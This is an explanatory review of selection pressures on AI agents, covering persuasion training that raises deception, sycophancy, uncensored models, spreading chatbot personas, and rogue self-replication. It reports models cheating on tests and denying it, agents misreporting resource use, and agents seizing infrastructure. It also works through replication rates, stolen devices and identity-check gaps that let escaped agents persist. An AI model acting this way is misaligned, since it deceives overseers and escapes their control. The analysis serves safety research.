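Good measurements of the delay from human approval are hard to find, and its effect depends heavily on the job. An agent that works for 40 minutes and then waits 10 for approval completes 20% fewer jobs if it handles them one at a time. If it can start another job while it waits, it may lose almost nothing. If only the first agent to act can profit, as when buying a mispriced asset, a 10-minute wait could lose it the whole gain.

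### When people reward the task on some days and good conduct on others

Customers and regulators are not always consistent about what they want. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked for a document can send it or withhold it.

All copies of one agent form a lineage. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice, and the same action is right for all of them. Copies that take it leave m successors each, and the others leave none. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A lineage whose copies always complete the task grows until the first generation in which conduct is rewarded, on average the fifth, and then dies out.

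A lineage can protect itself by dividing its copies between the two actions. If a share f of them completes the task, the lineage multiplies by m · f in a task generation and by m · (1 − f) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

G(f) = log m + 0.8 · log f + 0.2 · log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.8. The growth that any other split loses is

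G(0.8) − G(f) = 0.8 · log(0.8 / f) + 0.2 · log(0.2 / (1 − f))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

| Copies that complete the task | Chance that a given copy is right | Growth lost per generation | Typical size after 10 generations, relative to the 80/20 lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 | 15% |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | 100% |
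| 90% | 74% | 0.04 | 64% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.14 | 25% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.43 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite | Usually extinct |

Once the task's share is above 80%, raising it further improves an individual copy's chances but slows the growth of its lineage. Each generation, a 95/5 split leaves the lineage about 13% smaller than the best split would have.

The result depends on strong assumptions: all copies face the same state, the wrong action leaves no offspring, the reward frequencies stay fixed, and the lineage has so many copies that f is an exact share. If each copy instead faced its own customer, with independent demands, bad luck would average out and completing the task every time would be best. If the state were common to all copies in half of the generations, the best split would be 88/12. In the July investigation, the commercial models lost a job, but no provider withdrew every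 copy of them. The mathematical model fits better when a regulator bans a product or a developer withdraws a whole version.

Within those limits, an absolute ban does a lineage no harm in the model if people never reward the banned action. The fastest-growing lineage never takes that action, so an agent without the ban can only do worse. But if people reward the action even 5% of the time, a lineage with an absolute ban dies the first time they do, after 20 encounters on average. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend banning actions in particular situations rather than banning whole kinds of action. A filter that blocks all attack code, whoever submits it, is a broad ban of the sort that does badly in their model.

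Bans become more valuable when a single violation can end the whole deployment. Brennan and colleagues compare agents that learn from experience with agents that have a built-in ban. They consider 100 copies that meet a situation 139 times:

| Agent | Survival if people never reward the action and one violation ends the deployment | Survival if people reward the action 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
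| Learns with no initial leaning | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| Learns, but starts with a very strong leaning against the action | 25% | 0.1% |
| Has an absolute ban | 100% | 0.1% |

In the right-hand column, violating the rule is not fatal, but the deployment ends if people reward the forbidden action and none of the 100 copies has taken it. The agents that are safest when the rule is right do worst when it is wrong. A developer who chooses a constraint therefore relies partly on a guess about what people will want.

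If an agent weighs good conduct against profit and gives the task any fixed positive weight, a large enough reward will make it break the rule almost every time, even where people never approve. Brennan and colleagues define the agent's "price" as the reward at which it becomes more likely than not to break the rule. Larger rewards don't have this effect on an agent that learns from how often people reward each action, but its environment can retrain it. About 100 rounds in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks undo 100 lessons in good conduct, and the first violation will probably come within 12 rounds.

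A constraint-free agent can withhold a document whenever that benefits it, and its lineage can adopt the 80/20 split, so the doomed and surviving lineages do not correspond to constraint-free and constrained agents. The model equally penalises agents that always pursue the task and agents that always refuse it. It gives a reason to expect selection against recklessness, which is a weaker conclusion than selection for safety rules.

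### Constraints that attract partners

Economists have long known that a person can gain by being unable to do something. Brennan and colleagues build on research, begun by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992, that treats preferences as traits under selection. People in these models act on their preferences, but the preferences spread according to the material gains they bring. A taste for fairness can spread even though it sometimes makes people turn down money, because others who see that they have it treat them differently. The economist Robert Frank made a related argument about emotions in 1988. If others can tell that guilt would stop someone from stealing, that person gets jobs in which theft would be impossible to detect.

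A safety constraint could work in the same way for an AI agent. Suppose a partner can hire an agent for a job. If the agent does the job honestly, each side earns 10. If it cheats, it earns 15 and the partner loses 10. If the partner doesn't hire it, both get nothing. When partners can see which agents have constraints, they hire only those. Constrained agents then earn 10, while constraint-free agents earn nothing even though they have more options.

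When partners cannot tell constrained agents from constraint-free ones, they will hire any agent as long as more than half are constrained. Constraint-free agents then earn 15, compared with 10 for constrained agents, so their share of the population grows. Once it reaches half, partners no longer gain from hiring and stop. Both kinds of agent lose their income, and the constrained agents get no benefit from a constraint that would have won them business if partners could observe it.

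Between these extremes, partners may be able to pay for a check that reveals an agent's type. Suppose the check is always accurate, costs 1, and saves the partner 10 whenever the agent would have cheated. It is then worth buying only if more than 10% of agents are constraint-free. Below that level, constraint-free agents become more common because partners hire without checking, and above it they become less common because every partner checks. The population settles with 10% constraint-free agents and a third of partners checking, which brings the average earnings of a constraint-free agent down to 10. Frank found a similar mixture of honest and dishonest people when scrutiny has a cost. In this example, reducing the cost of a check to 0.1 would reduce the constraint-free share to 1%, but only free checks would eliminate it.

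Finding out whether an AI agent cheats takes more than asking it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's monitor caught them by reading what they did, but it may miss some cases, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds. An agent that cheats rarely, or in ways the monitor does not recognise, can keep a reputation for honesty.

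Public tests such as Gray Swan's reduce the checking each buyer has to do, since thousands of buyers can use one result. But the results apply to a model as its developer supplies it, and an operator may have changed its instructions or removed its safety training. To rely on an agent's constraints, a partner needs evidence about the specific agent that will do the job.

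## How users and buyers spread one kind of agent or the other

People decide which agents multiply, mostly by choosing between products. Suppose a constraint costs a buyer c per job, in money or delay, and prevents harm that would average H per job. If the buyer would bear a share b of that harm, the constraint is worth its cost when

b · H > c

If the constraint costs $1 a job and prevents an average of $10 in harm, a buyer who would bear 20% of that harm should want it. A buyer who would bear only 5% saves a net 50 cents a job by going without it, and other people lose $9.50. Liability law raises b, the buyer's share of the harm, and a government that buys only constrained agents can have a similar effect.

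This rule assumes that buyers know which agents have the constraint. Often they don't, and the outcome then depends on who suffers the harm.

| | Buyers can recognise the constraint | Buyers cannot recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on the buyer | Constrained agents gain customers if the harm exceeds the cost | The cheaper agent wins, even if it does more harm |
| Harm falls on others | Buyers avoid the constraint if it costs them anything | Buyers judge by results, so agents gain if breaking rules improves their results |

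### Careful agents in a market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products off a market. His example was used cars, whose sellers know which are bad ("lemons") while buyers do not. The same can happen to AI agents if careful work costs more to supply.

Suppose four suppliers offer agents for the same job, and their costs are $10, $20, $30 and $40. The extra money pays for checking, and each agent's work is worth 20% more to the buyer than it costs the supplier. Buyers cannot tell the agents apart, so they will pay only what the average agent on the market is worth.

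| Cost of the agents on the market | What buyers will pay | Agent that its supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $20, $30, $40 | $30 | $40 |
| $10, $20, $30 | $24 | $30 |
| $10, $20 | $18 | $20 |
| $10 | $12 | None |

All four agents were worth more than they cost, but only the least careful one is still sold. The suppliers of the other three left the market because more careful agents cost more to run. If the most careful agent were the cheapest to run, its supplier could stay in the market at any of these prices.

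Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can sustain a market in which buyers can't easily judge quality. Published safety tests can do the same for agents if somebody acts on them. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another. The paper classed 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, which persisted even though the facts were available to check. More capable models were no less likely to send or receive such emails.

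An agent with private information does not always profit from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over groceries. In some trials, only the seller knew both sides' price limits. A judging model rated these sellers between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true, yet the buyers still got the better deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, the less informed buyer got 70% of the gain from trade.

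Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents to maximise profit made them better negotiators and less honest. When buyers and sellers were trained together, sellers came out ahead, and the two sides gained less in total than untrained agents had. The sellers hid a price limit rather than the quality of the goods, so the experiment doesn't test Akerlof's model directly. But it suggests that dishonesty may earn an agent little until somebody selects for profit.

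### Training a model on what its audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this kind of selection in three simulated markets. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real politicians, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each item, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20 people, using a short biography for each.

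El and Zou trained the models with two methods, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the losing message. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. El and Zou then tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new items per market and used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harmful content. Each pair of figures in the table gives rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second.

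| Market and model | Contests won against the original model | Problem | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% |
| | | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% |
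| Elections, Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | Populism | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| | | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose under both methods. El and Zou call this trade of alignment for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain".

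The absolute changes are small, however. The most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from about 17 of Qwen's posts in 1,024 to 49. The number of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from about 9 to 15, and its sales barely increased. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 15% under one method and 29% under the other.

The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from a Llama run and the harms from a Qwen run.

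The definitions matter too. El and Zou counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation, such as a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78. They counted charged phrases like "take back" as populism, although politicians routinely use them. An invented claim that a watch case was made of silicone is a clearer example of deception.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, and on average misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

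Real people also preferred the trained model's product descriptions. El and Zou showed participants pairs of descriptions by Llama, one written before training with text feedback and one after, and participants chose the later one in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). If sales determined how often an agent was copied, and shoppers always compared two randomly chosen pitches, a rare agent with that win rate would be copied about 12% more often than its rivals. It would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 40 rounds.

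The misrepresentation that GPT-4o detected can explain only a small part of this advantage. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if misrepresentation raised the win rate of those pitches from 50% to 100%, it would add 1.3 percentage points to the overall win rate, which rose by about six. A company could probably discard the flagged pitches and keep most of the sales. Vague exaggeration such as "high-quality materials" may have contributed more, and a check for outright falsehoods could miss it.

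### Stronger and weaker results from 2026

In a later experiment, dishonesty was more closely tied to success. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to spot. Another model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The training reward depended almost entirely on how much that likelihood changed.

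After 100 steps of training, Qwen3-8B shifted a stubborn juror who began at 10% by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 37 before training. The trained models invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. Across 8,800 trials, misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and invented evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, even after Wei and colleagues allowed for differences between cases. Logical argument was also associated with conviction, and the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics.

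A developer can change that. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by explaining to the models which tactics were acceptable, training them on a few honest examples and subtracting points for dishonest tactics. The penalty works like a higher b in the buyer's rule, since it makes the party that benefits from a lie bear some of the loss. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence did not reliably help by itself.

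In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts from a client who saw only their public claims. After a session, each agent rewrote its own instructions based on what had happened. Where the rules allowed deception, one rewrite raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 12% to 56%, and the model told more falsehoods. Allowing deception without a rewrite raised GPT-5's win rate only from 6% to 8%, although the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

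Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. One rewrite is too short a process to establish that, but it does show that agents can learn to deceive more effectively from a single round of feedback.

Rewarding success does not always make agents lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave agents reasons to mislead and found no clear change in their behaviour after 50 steps of reward training, half as many as Wei and colleagues used. Training aimed at honesty did reduce how often the model lied.

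### The pull of flattery

A flattering assistant can harm the person who chooses it. Users may not notice, because bad advice seems good when it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't flatter them.

Users also choose flattery when they have alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then asked which one they would most like to continue with. The flattering assistant got 54.6% of the choices. If developers copied assistants in proportion to those choices, its fitness would be 1.6 times the average. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say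 it gave the most useful advice.

Making an assistant more flattering doesn't always make it more popular. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared two flattering assistants with an ordinary one and a strictly objective one on everyday tasks. The ordinary assistant had the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73. During the experiment, people still exchanged about as many messages with the objective assistant as with the others.

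Flattery is more common in some intimate conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who had become delusional and found signs of flattery in over 80% of the AI's messages. Conversations tended to last longer after affectionate messages. A developer who selects for time spent chatting therefore favours companions that keep vulnerable users talking.

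Warning users about a chatbot's flattery makes them less likely to be convinced of something false but does not eliminate the risk, according to the model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The risk remains even for a user who updates beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. For scale, Michigan Public (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. The estimate does not separate people made ill by a chatbot from those who were already ill.

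OpenAI has faced this pressure itself. In April 2025 it released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o. The essay *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* reports secondhand that people who tested that version came back more often. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after the public complained about the flattery.

### The demand for models that don't refuse

Some buyers look for an agent without constraints. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 17,104 candidate models on Hugging Face by searching for terms related to uncensored AI. That is less than 1% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues placed in family trees. This share doesn't measure downloads or use, and a single popular model can have more users than thousands of obscure ones.

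Applications give a better idea of demand. 10a Labs found that in mid-2024, programmers published about 30 new applications built for uncensored models each month. By late 2025, they published between 140 and 188 a month. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

The growth began before the number of uncensored models jumped, and it coincided with improvements to Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama makes it easy to install. How far a model spreads therefore depends on convenience as well as on which requests it will fulfill, and a constrained model may spread further than an unconstrained one that is harder to install.

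Venice.ai, an online service, sells access to both uncensored models and mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because its customers can choose either kind, its sales records could measure their preference far better than counts of files can.

Business customers have more reason to want constraints, since an agent with access to a company's accounts can do the company serious damage. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a race among developers towards better alignment, but figures for what customers pay would be better evidence of this demand. The demand probably also varies by job. A company might insist on strict limits for its accounting agent, whose mistakes it pays for, but choose a sales agent purely by how much it sells.

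### Personas that users spread themselves

Users can also spread a way of behaving without copying any model. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas (characters a model takes on in conversation) whose users came to believe they had "awakened" a conscious being. The personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and the users posted the text online. Most cases began with GPT-4o.

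Users spread the personas by sharing "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on the newer GPT-5, and about half worked. Users also saved "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some published long manifestos in the hope that developers would train future models on them. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes groups on Reddit and Discord working together to spread the ideas.

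The personas were rare. Lopez had confirmed 115 cases, some of them harmless, and guessed with little confidence that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 in all. About 800 million people were using ChatGPT at the time, so that would be one case for every 80,000 to 400,000 users.

Their numbers also depended heavily on one product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase in early April. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI retired the model. Users mourned it and campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days. New cases kept appearing. A company can remove the model that a persona depends on, but devoted customers can press the company to bring it back. Personas that have moved to open-weight models can keep running without the company.

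A commenter on Lopez's article objected that comparing the personas to parasites leaves out what the users believe, since somebody who thinks a conscious being is in trouble will try to help it. Lopez replied that a persona can be harmful even when its users mean well, and that many users were also drawn in by feeling important. The objection still matters for predicting growth, because a persona that spreads through a belief will spread less if people stop believing it.

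*Persona Parasitology*, by Raymond Douglas, treats the underlying pattern of text as the thing that replicates, and the persona as its symptom. On this view, a persona can be friendly while the pattern behind it does harm, and the amount of harm depends on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship can persist only while the user is well enough to keep talking. But if it spreads through training data, the user only has to upload a manifesto, and any harm the user suffers afterward doesn't hinder the spread.

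Douglas predicted that distinct strains would emerge by late 2026, each suited to its own route of spread, and that continued uniformity would be evidence against strong selection. Douglas also expected symbols such as the spiral to change more readily than useful habits such as sharing seeds, but so far the symbols look stable. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that communities interested in AI consciousness have converged on similar imagery, with the spiral at its centre. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found related themes, including resonance and persistence, in text that spread between AI agents in experiments. Douglas allowed for this, since the spiral might itself help a persona spread by suggesting growth and recursion.

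## How unauthorised agents would obtain computing power, money and copies

The chatbot personas needed users to copy them and companies to run the models behind them. An unauthorised agent, one outside the control of any developer or operator, would have to arrange both for itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 paper by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. A year later METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described "rogue replication" as a separate threat, in which agents gather resources and evade shutdown.

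Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and broken out of their own test environments, but still classed full escape as hypothetical. Other people control most of what an escaped agent would need.

| What the agent needs | Who can refuse it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A model to run on | The developer, if the model is closed | Anyone can download an open-weight model |
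| Machines | Cloud providers and the owners of devices | Stolen accounts and poorly secured devices |
| Money | Banks, payment networks and currency exchanges | Human accomplices |
| Customers | Websites, app stores and identity schemes | Accounts in a real person's name |
| Time | Anyone able to find the agent and switch it off | Countries that do not cooperate |

### How many successors each copy leaves

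Let R be the average number of successors that a copy leaves before somebody shuts it down. Take the typical life of one copy as a period, and let e be the number of new escapes in each period. If there are N copies now, the number in the next period is

N′ = R · N + e

If R is below 1, the population settles where losses equal new escapes:

N = e / (1 − R)

If R is above 1, it grows without limit. With 10 new escapes per period, starting from none, the numbers are:

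| Periods | Copies if R = 0.5 | Copies if R = 0.9 | Copies if R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 65 | 159 |
| 50 | 20 | 99 | About 11,600 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | About 1.4 million |

This is the same kind of balance as between mutation and selection, with 1 − R in place of the disadvantage s. At an R of 0.9, the average escape produces ten copies in all before its line ends. Halving the number of escapes halves the population, and so does reducing R from 0.9 to 0.8. When R is above 1, preventing escapes helps much less, and at an R of 1.1, halving them delays growth by only about seven periods. A single escape can still die out by bad luck when R is above 1, but repeated escapes give the agent more chances to spread.

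### Copying in laboratory tests

For an agent that takes over other people's machines, R is the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime multiplied by the share that succeed. If one attempt in three succeeds, a copy must last long enough to make more than three attempts for the number of copies to grow.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents succeeded when told to break into a server through a faulty web application and install a working model there, along with the software that turns it into an agent. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models installed copies of themselves. Claude and GPT models cannot copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

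| Model that did the copying | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded 6% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

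In a market, a refusal can win customers as well as lose them, but when agents spread by copying themselves, it only reduces the number of successors. Qwen3.6-27B produced nearly four times as many copies per run as Qwen3.5-122B, partly because it refused less often. Selection among self-copying agents would therefore favour models that don't refuse, and removing a model's safety training gives it that advantage immediately.

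The 81% for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about R, however, because Opus's successor is a Qwen model, which may inherit its instructions but not its ability. Later generations depend on what the Qwen model can do. Air and colleagues tested this too, by starting new attacks from servers that an earlier copy had taken over. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19% against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Each target had a different weakness, so the rate may have fallen because the later targets were harder. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to leave one successor.

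In another trial, Qwen3.6-27B, given a single prompt, copied itself from a server in Canada to the United States, then Finland, then India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every attempt took that long and a third succeeded, a copy that lasted three hours would leave slightly more than one successor on average, provided it always had another target.

That last condition is the hardest to meet. Each target had one easily exploited weakness, no defences and a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the experimenters made the next target easy for the agent to find. Few servers on the internet combine expensive hardware with so little protection. The experiment is good evidence that a model can copy itself repeatedly, but it barely narrows the plausible range of R outside the laboratory.

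Other tests give different rates, mainly because they give the agent different amounts of help. *SOCK* (2025), a set of self-replication tasks, reports success in 26 of 40 model-task pairings, but it counts copying to the same machine as well as to another one. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an AI worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that found about 80% of weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those it found and then copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying the three gives an overall rate of about 37%. The worm failed most often at breaking in, whereas the Qwen models in the other experiment failed most often when handing the copying over to a second agent. This is probably because the worm had ready-made tools for copying.

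*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025 and finds that their results conflict. In one, an older Qwen model copied itself in 70% of runs when it had direct access to the target. The other tested the component skills separately, and its results suggested that models still fell short. No agent in either study gathered resources, avoided detection and expanded without human help.

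### Stolen machines

A copy running on a hijacked machine pays no rent, so it doesn't need an income, but the machine must be powerful enough to run it. Large models need data-centre hardware, which its owners have reason to watch closely. Cheap household devices, which are far more numerous and often badly protected, can't run these models.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested such devices for Anthropic. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, each box cost about $55, so the set cost about $825. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly 34,000 a day, so a 500-token step in a task would take 21 minutes. An agent this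 slow could still spread, but it would struggle to compete for paid work with anyone who rents a GPU.

Zhou and Freeman also planted an AI worm on one of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle. Small models could do many of the steps separately, and later copies did better when earlier ones left them notes. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Because later copies inherit what earlier ones learned, R could rise as a lineage gets older.

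Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the open access themselves and called their result an upper bound on real-world success. If progress continued at its past rate, they expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 and thought self-replicating small models might follow soon after. The criticisms don't refute that forecast, but they show how much it depends on extrapolation.

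Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to double in number within days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in two months. Cleaning half the infected devices every three days would hold the number steady, but nobody can shut the worm down centrally, and the owner of an infected TV box may never notice that it has become slow. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic recommends hardening devices and preparing for "a world where they are here to stay".

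The developer's own data centre is another possible source of free machines. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether AI agents could already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. It suggests they might want to because developers reward models for appearing to solve problems by any available means, and more computing power helps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. An agent there has powerful hardware and may be near where a closed model's weights are stored, but one company owns all the machines and can switch them off.

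### Can a copy pay its rent?

An agent that rents its machines has to earn more than they cost. If a suitable GPU rents for $2 an hour, a year's rent is $17,520. GPT-6 Astra's final balance of $15,515 in Vending-Bench would not have covered that, though a GPU can usually run several tasks at once.

Let y be a copy's daily earnings, c its daily rent, T the number of days before somebody shuts it down, and k the cost of setting up a successor, including accounts and deposits. If the copy spends all its profit on successors,

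R = (y − c) · T / k

| Situation | Earnings per day | Rent per day | Days before shutdown | Cost of a successor | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60 | $48 | 30 | $500 | 0.72 |
| The agent earns more | $70 | $48 | 30 | $500 | 1.32 |
| GPUs get cheaper | $60 | $36 | 30 | $500 | 1.44 |
| The agent earns more, but a provider finds it sooner | $70 | $48 | 20 | $500 | 0.88 |
| The agent earns more, but identity checks raise set-up costs | $70 | $48 | 30 | $700 | 0.94 |

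The amounts are invented, but they show how sensitive R is to earnings when the profit margin is thin. A 17% rise in earnings nearly doubles R. If a payment company froze 15% of the earnings in the second row, R would fall from 1.32 to 0.69.

Competition will tend to keep that margin thin. Anyone can run the same open-weight model lawfully and sell the same work, without paying for stolen identities or losing machines to sudden shutdowns. If lawful operators compete until prices barely cover their costs, an unauthorised agent with higher costs loses money. It could avoid that loss by doing work that lawful operators refuse, such as fraud, but then it would face the costs that limit human criminals.

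An agent that doesn't run its own model can avoid most of the rent. *Personality self-replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent can reproduce by copying the files. In Vending-Bench, a year's use of GPT-6 Astra cost $810, less than a twentieth of the rent in the example. If a real agent earned as much as the simulated one and had the same 30 days and $500 set-up cost, its R would be about 2.3.

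An agent that runs on a provider's model depends on a company that can refuse to serve it. That company sees every request, can close the account and can search for other accounts that behave the same way. Switching to an open-weight model hosted by a less careful company would weaken that control. *Personality self-replicators* says such agents aren't a likely threat to humanity's existence, but it compares them to computer viruses and warns that evolution could quickly make the problem worse.

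### Accounts, payments and permission

Cloud companies, banks and websites already check their customers, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests of the skills that replication requires, models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. These checks vary between companies and countries. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

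Identifiers for agents could extend these checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes tying an agent's actions to a person or company responsible for them, and certifying facts about the agent's behaviour. Payment companies are developing something similar. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign a digital mandate stating what their agent may buy. A shop that accepted only such payments could refuse to sell to an agent that no user had authorised.

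This protection works only if merchants also refuse anonymous agents, because otherwise an unauthorised agent can decline to show an identifier or pose as a human. Websites have begun to contest such disguises in court. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, arguing that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that the agent acted for users who had authorised it. Such lawsuits can restrain companies, but a website has nobody to sue if nobody controls the agent.

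Agents have already tried to get round such limits while still running on their developer's machines. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the security firm Asymmetric found records of OpenAI's agents trying to create accounts and sending requests through other companies' services. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes an OpenAI model that ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Both cases are evidence that agents will take resources without permission in order to finish a job, though these agents were not trying to support themselves.

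The gaps in these checks affect R in different ways. With a stolen account, an agent can use the owner's identity and credit until the owner sees the bill, which makes a successor cheaper but shortens the time it can run. Hosting the successor in an uncooperative jurisdiction lengthens that time, because the hosting company may ignore requests to shut it down. Nobody can withhold an open-weight model from an agent. In Air and colleagues' tests, some agents chose on their own to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first server.

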